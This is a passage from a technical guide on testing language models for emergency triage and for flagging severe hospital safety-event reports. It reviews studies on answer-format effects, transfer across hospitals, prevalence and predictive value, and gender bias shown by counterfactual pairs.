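For example, when the six models had to pick a letter for the patient with ketoacidosis and no measurements, they chose D in all 12 runs. In free text, they typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. One judge counted only 3 of the 12 free-text answers as D, and the other counted 6.

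The scale has no letter for same-day advice, which is more urgent than C (up to 48 hours) and less urgent than D. The models seem to have rounded it up when they had to choose a letter, and the judges often rounded it down. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage in the four emergency vignettes had been scored as C. The 50% in the table therefore includes many answers that would have got the patient seen the same day.

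By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text responses also made going to the emergency department depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A patient with a glucose meter can follow advice that depends on a glucose reading, but software that sorts an inbox needs a single triage level.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, used a more detailed scoring rule. Reviewers chose the triage level that the answer linked to the symptoms in the question and ignored advice that depended on symptoms the patient had not mentioned. They had a separate category for answers that gave no timing or place of care, because otherwise a scorer would have to guess a level for them. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, between 2% and 6% of each chatbot's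 answers contained no explicit triage recommendation.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also asked a physician to label 24 answers, most of them deliberately difficult, without seeing the judges' labels. The physician then reviewed the 15 most disputed answers again and always agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended. But the level the physician thought was right fell within the original study's accepted range for only 6 of the 15. Much of the disagreement was therefore about medicine, and better judges would not resolve it.

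The asthma label matters most because, if C had been acceptable for the asthma patient, only the 5 errors in 32 responses about ketoacidosis would remain, a rate of 16%. The physician in the replication did not think D was the only defensible answer. The original study's label was based on the judgement of three physicians and the guidelines they used. It is well supported in the version with measurements, where a raised carbon dioxide level and a low peak flow suggest that the patient's breathing may soon fail. The researchers removed this evidence from the other version but kept the same label, so the objection is stronger there.

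### What remains unsettled

The replication shows that a reported under-triage rate can triple when the format changes. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health gave better advice than the original study reported, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues never tested that product. They also collected new answers in each format, so they can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They didn't fully isolate the effect of requiring a letter answer either, since the model was told to explain its answer in the original prompt and told not to in the letter-only prompt.

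Format can't be the whole explanation either, because different models gave very different answers to identical prompts. The replication included all 16 original variants of each of the two emergency vignettes without measurements. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 32 cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 16. ChatGPT Health had chosen it in 17. Claude was also far more sensitive to the relative's remark than ChatGPT Health had been. For the patient with ketoacidosis, Claude chose emergency care in all 8 variants without the remark and in only 1 of the 8 with it.

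Testing a model outside its product can also miss parts of that product. ChatGPT Health shows a banner with a crisis line number when it detects a risk of suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios of suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. The replication could not have found this fault because the banner is part of the product, not the underlying model.

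Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the replication. Neither group let the model ask a question and receive an answer, so neither tested triage as a conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing conversational triage with scripted answers, so that every model gets the same facts if it asks for them.

### Information that arrives in stages

A triage nurse learns the facts one at a time, but most tests give the model all of them at once. As the previous section described, Srirag and colleagues found that six models agreed much less with the reference labels when reading conversations instead of completed records.

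The researchers cut each of 425 simulated conversations at five points and asked the model for a triage level each time. The first cut came after four turns, when the patient had stated the chief complaint (the main reason for coming). Later cuts added medical history, further symptoms and vital signs until the model had the whole conversation.

The additional information did not help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored a weighted kappa of 0.39 after four turns and 0.35 after the whole conversation, compared with 0.70 on the completed records. The best model on the conversations, a version of Google's Gemma 4, scored 0.47 after four turns and 0.46 at the end. Deleting the first four turns lowered the models' scores by up to 0.21, while deleting later passages made almost no difference.

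The models could find the later facts but used them badly when choosing a level. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs from the rest of the conversation, both found more of them in the urgent cases. For four open models, the researchers could also measure the probability the model gave to the correct level. As the conversation went on, the typical probability fell to between a half and a sixth of what it had been after four turns.

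All six models also underestimated the urgency of some of the most urgent patients, and their answers clustered at levels 2 and 3. A majority vote would be a poor remedy because the models agreed with each other more than with the reference labels.

The simulation may account for part of the gap between records and conversations. The models scored 0.48 to 0.63 at the end of 50 conversations written by emergency clinicians, compared with 0.33 to 0.46 at the end of the simulated ones. Reading past the opening turns did not clearly improve scores on the clinician-written conversations either, though 50 conversations are too few to rule out a moderate improvement.

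Safety-event reports can grow in the same way, as when a later scan reveals that a fall caused bleeding in the brain. If the hospital group wants the model to reread reports after each addition, it should collect past reports in which an addition revealed severe harm, and run the model on the versions from before and after the addition. Testing only the first versions would not show whether the model relies on the opening sentence and leaves the updated report unflagged.

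### People who supply the information

In most tests, the person who writes the case knows which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured what happens when ordinary people have to supply those facts. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios to act out, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

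The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as often as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and, in a separate experiment, had a language model play the patient.

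| Who consulted the model | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody: the model received the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A language model playing the patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A real participant | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

Participants with a language model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

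Bean and colleagues found losses at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because participants had left something out. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Participants then failed to use much of what the models had told them. On average, a model suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were correct. The conditions participants chose were not much more likely to be right.

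The simulated patients were a poor substitute for real ones because they were too successful on average and too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the chosen course of action was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. The simulated patients' scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. A hospital that uses one language model to play the patient and another to do triage may therefore overestimate how well the triage will work with real patients.

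All three models are now old, and the participants were not ill, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Newer models may ask better questions, but a hospital can't assume this or infer it from scores on medical exam questions, because Bean and colleagues found almost no relationship between those scores and the results with real people.

This problem affects some projects more than others. If the model will only read portal messages, a test on real messages already includes the omissions patients make. The same is true of the hospital group's safety-event reports. But if the group replaced its reporting form with a chat in which the model questions the nurse, the old reports would no longer be an adequate test. The group would have to ask nurses to report prepared incidents through the new system and check the resulting labels.

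### Testing the planned set-up

The hospital group should test the whole setup it intends to use and test at least one alternative format to see how much the result depends on the format.

1. **Fix the set-up.** The group records the exact prompt, the model version and its settings, and the code that reads the answer. A change to any of these calls for a new test. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a long instruction to reason like a frontline clinician, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, up from 74.2% in free text, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. These figures come from a single run. An early version of their code also misread answers that contained formatting and reported over-triage that had not occurred. A program that searches the hospital group's answers for the word "severe" would make a similar mistake with "not severe".

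2. **Use the real output.** If software will sort the reports by label, the group tests the labels "severe", "not severe" and "cannot tell". If specialists will read a short assessment in prose, they should score it by whether it would make them open the report that day. A confidence rating needs its own test before anyone uses it to decide which reports a person should check. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged.

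3. **Supply information as it will arrive.** The model gets the first saved version of each report, and later additions only if it will receive them in use. If staff or patients will talk to the model, real people from those groups take part in the test.

4. **Run an alternative format on the same reports.** The planned prompt might ask for a label alone, and the alternative for two sentences of reasoning followed by the label. Suppose the first flags 88 of 100 severe reports and the second flags 87. The totals look reassuring, but 8 reports might be flagged only by the first and 7 only by the second. Specialists should read those 15. If most are borderline, the definition of "severe" may need work. If they are plainly severe, the model's answer depends too much on the format, and the group should not rely on the 88%.

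5. **Name the format that counts in advance.** The group chooses it on the development set. If the alternative then does better on the test set, the group needs fresh reports to confirm the improvement.

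## Testing whether performance carries over to other sites and later cases

The hospital group drew its test set from all its hospitals over one year, so a sensitivity of 90% is an average across them. The model could still miss half of the severe reports at one hospital. The group also plans to use the model on next year's reports, and perhaps at a hospital it has just taken over, but the test set contains no reports from either.

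The easiest check is to break down the existing results by hospital, department, quarter, type of event and language of the report, which takes no new labels. Each group soon contains very few severe reports. Suppose the model flags 29 of 30 severe reports at a large hospital and 6 of 10 at a small one. If it were equally good at both, at least four of the five misses would fall at the small hospital only about 1% of the time, so the gap deserves a closer look. If the small hospital's figure were 8 of 10, at least two of the three misses would fall there about 15% of the time, which could easily be luck. Even if the model were equally good everywhere, a team that checked 20 such breakdowns would have nearly a one-in-five chance of finding at least one gap as unlikely as the first. Specialists should read the missed reports before anyone acts on the percentages.

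A breakdown can't show how the model would perform at a hospital that played no part in its development. Before anyone starts on the prompt, the team should set aside all reports from one or two hospitals, and the most recent few months of reports from every hospital. If the team splits the reports at random instead, the prompt's writers will have seen every hospital's abbreviations and habits. With a trained classifier, a team can leave out each hospital in turn, retrain on the rest and test on the one left out. This is hard to do properly with a prompt, because its writers can't forget the reports they have read.

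A held-out hospital may be an easy test if it belongs to the same group as the others, and the result would be weak evidence of how the model would perform at a hospital that joins from outside. *Applying machine learning and natural language processing to patient safety event reports* used reports from several hospitals, but cautions that all were in one health system and may share its language, format and culture.

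On each of these splits, the group should also score the severity that reporters picked from the menu and a simple classifier trained on the group's own labelled reports. If the model and the reporters' choices both score worse at one hospital, the reports or the labels there are probably harder. If only the model scores worse, the problem is more likely to be the model or the prompt.

### A classifier that failed at other hospitals

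In *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect high-severity reports in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation. They had 7,094 reports filed at their own institution between 2012 and 2020, and 571 labelled reports from SAFRON, an International Atomic Energy Agency system that covers more than 50 facilities.

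One classifier was a support vector machine, an older method that here used word counts. The other was BlueBERT, a small language model trained on medical abstracts and hospital notes. The table shows how often each classifier scored a randomly chosen high-severity report above a randomly chosen low-severity one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Classifier | Training reports | Own institution | SAFRON |
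| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine | Own institution | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| BlueBERT | Own institution | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| BlueBERT | Own institution, then SAFRON | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The SAFRON test had only 115 reports, 39 of them high-severity, so a classifier that guessed would often score between about 0.39 and 0.61. Therefore, neither classifier trained at the home institution was clearly better than guessing on these outside reports. There was no sign of this problem in the home results, where the support vector machine scored slightly higher than individual employees (0.85 to 0.81) on 59 reports that staff had edited for clarity.

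Further training on about 340 SAFRON reports brought BlueBERT back to 0.78. That is encouraging for a hospital that can label a few hundred reports, but the retrained model was still imprecise. When Beidler and colleagues set it to flag a fifth of the SAFRON reports, it found 18 of the 39 high-severity ones. To find 31, it had to flag half of all reports.

### Finding the cause of a drop

Part of the drop may have come from the labels. The home institution scores events from 0 to 4, and the researchers counted 3 and 4 as high-severity. SAFRON has six levels, including "potential serious" and "potential major", and the researchers counted everything above "minor" as high-severity. A member of the home institution's safety committee had judged this the closest match, but severity scales differ in how much weight they give to actual harm, possible harm and likelihood. About 16% of the home reports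 and 34% of the SAFRON reports counted as high-severity. The same text could have received different labels in the two collections, in which case any classifier would get one of them wrong.

The hospital group could easily run into this, because its definition of "severe" excludes near misses. If specialists at the new hospital have always labelled the most dangerous near misses as severe, a model that follows the group's definition will appear to miss severe events.

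SAFRON reports were also longer, with a median of 71 words against 44 for the home reports, and BlueBERT read only about the first 150 words or word fragments. This cut off the end of roughly 12% of the SAFRON reports but only 4% of the home ones, and writers often describe the outcome at the end. Local abbreviations are another obstacle. The researchers expanded them with a hand-compiled dictionary, which made slightly more than one replacement per report.

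Hospitals also differ in who writes reports and what those people consider worth reporting. According to *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture*, the narrative text still varies significantly between institutions, although a global reference model for such reports has existed since 2015. In *Does one size fit all?*, Fong, Adams and colleagues (2024) measured how well four small language models predicted sentences from one American health system's reports. Medical models tended to do better on clinical narratives, and general models on everyday language, such as an account of a misunderstanding or a call to security. Predicting a sentence is a different task from judging severity, and the models are old. Still, reports from a hospital where porters and security staff file many of them will differ in language from those at a hospital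 where nurses write nearly all of them.

Some reports contain too little detail to judge severity. One example from Beidler and colleagues describes a wrong headrest during one treatment session. It leaves out which part of the body staff were treating and how many sessions the patient had, so even an expert can't tell whether the event was high-severity.

These causes need different remedies, and the hospital group can usually tell them apart with a few extra checks on the new hospital's reports.

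| Finding at the new hospital | Likely cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity and specificity hold, but positive predictive value is lower | Severe reports are rarer | Raise the cut-off, or keep the menu |
| The group's specialists reread the missed reports, mixed with others and without labels, and call them "not severe" | The hospital gives the label another meaning | Agree on one definition and relabel |
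| The model flags the missed reports once someone writes out the abbreviations | Local language | Add a glossary to the prompt |
| Specialists can't judge severity from the text either | Thin reports | Change the reporting form |

After any of these changes, the group needs fresh reports to confirm that the remedy worked.

### When severe reports are rarer

A difference in prevalence alone can make a model's flags much less reliable at a new site. In the earlier example, the model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1% of reports were severe, so about 15% of the reports it flagged were severe. If only 0.2% of reports are severe at the new hospital, perhaps because its staff report every trivial incident, that share falls to about 3.5%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

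| Per 10,000 reports | Existing hospitals | New hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 100 | 20 |
| Severe and flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Not severe but flagged | 495 | 499 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.4% | 3.5% |
| Cost of the model's errors at 50 to 1 | 995 | 599 |
| Cost of the menu's errors at 50 to 1 | 2,200 | 602 |

Specialists at the new hospital read about 29 flagged reports for each severe one they find, compared with 6 or 7 at the existing hospitals. A manager who tracked only the workload would miss this difference, because the model flags a similar share of reports at the existing hospitals (5.9%) and the new one (5.2%).

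The last two rows use the agreed cost ratio, on the assumption that the menu's sensitivity and false-alarm rate also carry over. At the existing hospitals, the model's errors cost less than half as much as the menu's. At the new hospital, they cost about the same, so the group would gain almost nothing by switching there.

A higher cut-off could restore some of the advantage. The odds that a report is severe are 1 to 99 at the existing hospitals and 1 to 499 at the new one, about a fifth as high. If severe and non-severe reports otherwise read the same at both, the odds for each report fall by the same factor. The group's cost ratio implies flagging any report with more than about a 2% chance of being severe. If the model's scores are accurate probabilities for the existing hospitals, the equivalent cut-off on those scores for the new one is about 9%. This adjustment corrects only for prevalence.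 If the extra reports at the new hospital are mostly about broken printers, specificity will probably be higher than 95%, and the group should measure it before moving the cut-off.

### The same effect in Australian reports

In *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports*, Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2017) trained support vector machines on reports from an Australian state's reporting system, with equal numbers at each of four risk levels. They then tested the models on a similarly balanced set, on a realistic mix of reports from the same system, and on reports from a teaching hospital with different reporting software.

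| Test set | Extreme-risk reports | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | High-risk reports | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced, 116 reports | 29 | 82.8% | 92.3% | 29 | 41.4% | 60.0% |
| State-wide mix, 4,837 reports | 25 | 84.0% | 11.2% | 95 | 43.2% | 7.2% |
| Independent hospital, 5,950 reports | 23 | 82.6% | 6.8% | 105 | 16.2% | 9.6% |

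For extreme-risk reports, the classifiers' sensitivity barely changed, and the published figures imply a specificity between 95% and 98% in all three tests. But positive predictive value fell from 92% on the balanced set to 11% and then 7% on the other two, mainly because extreme-risk reports made up a quarter of the balanced set and about 0.5% or less of the others. A hospital that had seen only the balanced result would have expected about one in 13 flags to be a false alarm, whereas 13 in 14 were false alarms at the independent hospital.

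For high-risk reports, the next level down, however, sensitivity dropped from 43% in the state-wide mix to 16% at the independent hospital. Prevalence can't explain the drop, because high-risk reports made up about 2% of both sets. Wang and colleagues mention differences in terminology and style between the systems, and a large overlap between the consequences that define high and medium risk. If a hospital's definition of "severe" covered both top levels, most of its severe reports would be in the high-risk level, which the classifiers handled badly.

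Words that suggest a serious event caused many of the false alarms, as in a report about a problem with a death certificate. Some alarms counted as false were correct. While checking the errors, the researchers found 18 reports of patient deaths that human classifiers had failed to label extreme-risk, a large number compared with the 48 reports labelled extreme-risk in the two realistic test sets. The automated classifiers also benefited from leakage, because their input included investigation findings.

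Wang and Magrabi (2025), in *Assessing the transferability of BERT to patient safety*, repeated the exercise with BERT, which takes word order into account, on test sets of the same sizes. For the type of incident, such as a fall or a medication error, BERT's F-score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was above 89% on all three. BERT also performed better on rare types than the neural networks they compared it with. For severity, however, the gains they highlight are at the medium and low levels, between 3.6% and 19.7%. Those levels contain nearly all the reports but very few of the ones the hospital group wants to find, so the strong results on incident type are no reason to expect good results on rare, severe events.

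### Later reports from the same hospitals

Testing on later reports is easier to arrange, and the best evidence on safety events is reassuring. Chen and colleagues further trained the small Llama 3.1 8B model to rank reports by severity. In one test, they trained it on the earliest 70% of their Canadian reports and tested it on the latest 20%. The 200 reports it ranked highest contained 81% of the severe ones. When they split the reports randomly instead, the figure was 83% among committee-reviewed reports and 77% in the full stream, so the model did about as well on later reports.

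They also made the comparisons that the hospital group should make. Their main measure was average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. It is calculated by going down the ranked list, noting the share of reports so far that were severe each time a severe report appears, and averaging those shares.

| Ranking of the full stream | Average precision |
| --- | --- |
| Severity picked by the reporter | 0.27 |
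| Best simple classifier based on word counts | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 trained to assign severity categories | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 trained to rank reports | 0.89 |

A simple classifier captured a good part of the improvement over the reporters' own ratings. A hospital has little reason to use a prompted model that can't beat such a classifier. The hospital group's classifier would probably be weaker, though, because the group has about 100 severe reports a year to train it on, while Chen and colleagues had 1,037 from eight years.

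All of these results come from one health system, and they may not carry over to others because the labels for the full stream depend on which reports its specialists escalated. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have partly learned those specialists' escalation habits. That knowledge would be useless or misleading at a hospital with different habits.

### Whether prompted models travel better

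All the classifiers described so far learned from labelled reports, and most are far smaller than a general-purpose model. BlueBERT, for example, has about 110 million parameters. There are good reasons to expect a prompted general model to lose less performance at a new site. It has not learned to associate a particular word with severe harm at one hospital, and its training data probably included many clinical abbreviations. A hospital can also give it a written definition of "severe" and replace that definition when the model moves.

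Any model's positive predictive value falls when prevalence drops, and its output will look wrong when judged against a different reference label. An abbreviation that only one ward uses is unlikely to appear in any training data. Prompted models can also perform poorly on rare categories. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* found that Llama 3.3 without extra training tended to mark uncommon symptoms in clinical notes as absent. Extra training raised its average F-score from 0.75 to 0.92, with the largest gains on those symptoms.

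The strongest evidence in favour of general models comes from emergency triage. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on later patients and on patients at another hospital. The first test used American emergency records, with 10,000 patients from 2014 to 2016 for training and 1,000 from 2017 to 2019 for testing. The second used 689 patients at one Korean hospital for training and 580 at another for testing. The table gives accuracy on the five triage levels, followed by weighted kappa.

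| Method | Later years | Second hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 56%, 0.31 | 47%, 0.37 |
| XGBoost, based on decision trees | 21%, 0.22 | 34%, 0.06 |
| Small neural network using BioBERT | 66%, 0.50 | 33%, 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 57%, 0.56 | 52%, 0.60 |
| GPT-4o with 40 similar past cases in the prompt | 68%, 0.65 | 72%, 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 64%, 0.60 | 59%, 0.66 |

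At the second hospital, GPT-4o did better than all three smaller trained methods, and adding examples of similar patients from the first hospital raised its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Adding forty fixed examples made no difference, so the benefit came from choosing relevant cases. The further-trained Llama model also performed well there. Large language models in general may therefore have this advantage, whether a hospital prompts them or trains them.

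Lee and colleagues conclude that language models are more robust to such shifts, but their design supports a narrower claim. They did not publish scores on new patients from the first hospital or the earlier years, so readers cannot calculate how much each method's performance fell at the second hospital or on later records. GPT-4o with only a prompt had not been trained on the first hospital's data, so both hospitals were equally new to it. Some of the methods it was compared with were also weak. For example, XGBoost ran on default settings and scored 21% on the later records, about what random guessing among five levels would give.

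The study included incomplete records too, but it did not score them separately, so it can't show how much missing information reduces performance. GPT-4o also assigned the most urgent level too rarely, which has little effect on overall accuracy because so few patients need that level. For the hospital group, this error would matter more than a few points of overall accuracy.

### Tests of prompted models on incident reports

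Researchers have tested prompted general models on incident reports several times, but mostly for labelling topics and causes. In an early example, *Accuracy of a proprietary large language model in labeling obstetric incident reports* (Johnson, Brown and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT-3.5 labelled reports with topics such as lactation support or supplies for resuscitating newborns, and had high sensitivity and specificity against human labels. Reports usually name topics like these, whereas severity often has to be inferred.

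Denecke and Paula (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*, tested Google's Gemma 2 on a harder task. They ran it on a laptop over 10,063 reports from the Swiss national database and checked 100 of the results by hand. It correctly identified the event in 92% of the checked reports (90% in the results section, 92% in the abstract), the cause in 84% and the contributing factors in 72%. In nine reports it supplied contributing factors although the text described none. Accuracy fell as the answer depended more on interpretation, which is a bad sign for rating severity. The reports come from many local systems and span 17 years, so they would suit a test across sites and periods, but 100 checked reports are too few to split by site or period. The researchers did not assess in detail whether the model understood the many German abbreviations.

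Newer models still add content that is not in the report. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the root causes of 19 published incidents. On average, the models found between 69% and 80% of the causes listed by an expert panel. Medical physicists found fabricated or unsupported content in 11% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% of those from OpenAI's o3, though they judged most of it minor. The incidents and their expert analyses were public, so both may have been in the models' training data. The researchers tried two private incidents as a check and were satisfied with the answers, but had no expert analysis to score them against.

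Outside healthcare, *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses Claude Sonnet to classify the AI Incident Database's reports of harm involving AI systems. Mylius's preliminary estimate, based on spot checks, is that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few were much further off. An error of one point may not matter on a chart of trends, but it could keep a report out of the hospital group's "severe" pile.

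These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no published tests of 2026 models on the severity of incident reports. A current model would probably score higher, but that would not show whether its performance carries over from one hospital to another. None of these four studies ran the same prompt at two hospitals and compared the scores.

A prompt can be specific to the place where it was developed. Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026), in *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, used OpenAI's o4-mini on reports from one Swedish region. When they relied on the model's own knowledge, its answers matched existing classifications 67% of the time, and adding written rules raised this to about 75%. They then added experienced hospital pharmacists' unwritten rules of thumb, used a second prompt to critique each answer, and refined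 the wording where the two prompts disagreed. On 200 new reports, the final version agreed with two pharmacists 96% of the time on whether a report concerned a medication error, and 76.5% of the time on which of eight kinds it was.

The 200 reports came from the same region, although the paper calls this an external validation. The paper also describes them as medication error reports but doesn't state how many the pharmacists rejected. If nearly all were medication errors, a model that always answered "yes" would have scored well too. The prompt includes unwritten rules that Västmanland's pharmacists follow, and pharmacists elsewhere may follow different ones.

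The hospital group should therefore test its existing prompt unchanged on the new hospital's reports, and then test a version with a local glossary and similar past cases from that hospital. The glossary and cases must come from reports outside the test. Finding enough severe reports will be the hardest part. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample would need about 29,500 reports to contain 59 severe ones, so the group will again have to oversample likely cases, this time from several years of reports. If the hospital files only 2,000 reports a year, about four will be severe, and no test there can establish the model's sensitivity with much confidence. In that case, specialists should keep reading the reports that staff mark as severe, regardless of the model's output.

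## Testing for bias between groups of people

A model that works equally well at every hospital can still miss a larger share of the severe reports about some patients than about others. Suppose the hospital group's model flags 90 of a year's 100 severe reports. Twelve of the 100 concern patients who needed an interpreter, and the model flags 9 of those (75%), compared with 81 of the other 88 (92%).

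Twelve reports are too few to tell whether this gap is real. The 95% interval for 9 out of 12 runs from roughly 43% to 95%, so the model might miss more than half of the severe reports about these patients, or it might do as well for them as for everyone else. If it were equally good for both groups, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least three of its ten misses fell among these twelve reports.

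The hospital group can collect additional reports of severe events involving patients who needed an interpreter and compare the error rates again. It can also take one report, write a second version that differs only in whether the patient needed an interpreter, and see whether the model's answer changes. It needs both tests. Comparing error rates shows whether a group of patients is worse off, whatever the reason. To choose a remedy, the hospital group also needs to know whether the model is reacting to the interpreter detail, which the second test shows.

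### What counts as equal treatment

Equal sensitivity means the model finds the same share of severe cases in each group. Calibration within groups means a given answer from the model implies the same risk in each group. For example, if 15% of flagged reports about one group are severe, 15% of flagged reports about the other group are also severe, and the shares match among unflagged reports too. Counterfactual invariance means the model's answer stays the same when a tester changes only the detail that identifies the group.

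A model can meet some of these definitions and fail others. Suppose two hospitals each test a model on 100 reports about patients who needed an interpreter and 100 about other patients, with the reports chosen to include many severe ones.

| | Model A, interpreter | Model A, others | Model B, interpreter | Model B, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged reports | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Severe among the flagged | 8 (80%) | 24 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
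| Severe among the unflagged | 9 of 90 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Sensitivity | 8 of 17 (47%) | 24 of 31 (77%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| New flags when the tester deletes the mention of an interpreter | 0 | n/a | 6 | n/a |

Model A is calibrated and ignores the mention of an interpreter, yet it misses more than half of the severe reports about patients who needed one. Model B is calibrated and equally sensitive for patients who did and did not need an interpreter, but it rates a report as less serious if it mentions one. Staff at that hospital may describe such events more fully, which would make up for the model's lower rating. If they stopped, a gap in sensitivity would appear.

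Some of these failures are unavoidable. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a proof by Chouldechova that when prevalence differs between groups, a model can't have both equal error rates and calibration, except in degenerate cases such as a perfect model. Suppose 600 of the hospital group's 10,000 reports concern patients who needed an interpreter, and 12 of those 600 are severe. Prevalence is then 2%, compared with about 0.9% for the rest. If the model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in both groups, 27% of its flags would be correct for patients who needed an interpreter and 15% for the others.

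The hospital group therefore has to choose which definition to prioritise. For this task it should choose equal sensitivity, because its own cost ratio gives a missed severe report far more weight than a false alarm. A difference in how often flags are correct mainly affects the specialists' workload.

### Comparing error rates between real groups

In a study of children's triage by Narang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini picked the more urgent of two patients with an overall accuracy of 73%, which hid a difference between age groups. When the model compared an infant with an adolescent, it was right nearly 90% of the time if the infant was more urgent, but only about half the time, no better than chance, if the adolescent was.

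A paired test on age would have been hard to interpret, because age is a legitimate reason to change a triage level. The same fever is more dangerous in a newborn than in a teenager. Comparing errors avoids this problem because the staff's levels already take age into account.

Error rates also reveal problems in the reports themselves. If a nurse could not ask a patient what happened, the report may leave out the pain or numbness that would have shown that the injury was severe. Adding or deleting the word "interpreter" won't restore the missing facts, so the model may give both versions the same wrong answer.

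To make the comparison, the hospital has to know which group each patient belongs to, but safety-event reports often omit this. The hospital group could link its reports to the language field in the medical record. The testers need that information even if the hospital group decides to hide it from the model.

There is little evidence from live use. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage published between 2010 and 2025. It describes the equity findings as projections that depend on assumptions, and calls for audits of calibration and equity by subgroup before routine use.

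### Five models and a change of gender

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one case that differ only in a detail such as the patient's gender. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes. Young and Matthews used such pairs to test five models on emergency triage.

The researchers built 9,368 short cases from visits to a Boston emergency department between 2011 and 2019. Each case gave the patient's real age, gender, vital signs, main complaint and medications, plus an invented first name that matched the patient's gender and race. For 9,346 of the cases, they made a second version with the other gender and a new name, but no other changes. The remaining 22 had complaints that fit only one sex, such as a problem in pregnancy. The five models assigned an Emergency Severity Index level to every version under four prompts, which produced 374,275 usable answers.

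The table shows the results with an ordinary prompt. The ratio is the number of flips in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did. The two middle columns follow from the flip rate and the ratio.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 2.15 |
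| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 1.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 0.92 |

DeepSeek and Mistral have similar flip rates, but only DeepSeek clearly disadvantages women. A hospital that compared flip rates alone would have ranked DeepSeek ahead of Mistral. For Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano, the difference between the sexes could be due to chance. Nemotron changes its answer in nearly half of all pairs, with only a slight bias against men, so it is unreliable for both sexes.

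The bias was strongest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Doctors have long worried about the same pattern in human triage. Gemini's bias grew with the patient's age, from a ratio of 0.91 for adults under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. In the heart attack research that Young and Matthews cite, by contrast, the gap in hospital deaths between the sexes was widest among younger patients. A tester who looks only for known human biases could therefore miss one that is specific to the model.

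DeepSeek is also a real example of a model that is calibrated but not invariant. Among the cases it placed at level 2, the hospital had admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men, and the gap between women and men was at most 1.3 percentage points at every level. An audit that checked only calibration would therefore have passed DeepSeek, even though it was the model with the strongest bias against women.

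### How much of a flip rate is noise

A model can answer the same text differently on two occasions, even with settings meant to prevent this, so a flip rate needs to be compared with how often answers change when the text does not. Young and Matthews ran 500 unchanged cases through Gemini twice, and 2 of the 499 usable pairs of answers differed (0.4%). They did not repeat this check with the other four models, and a different company hosted Gemini for the main test.

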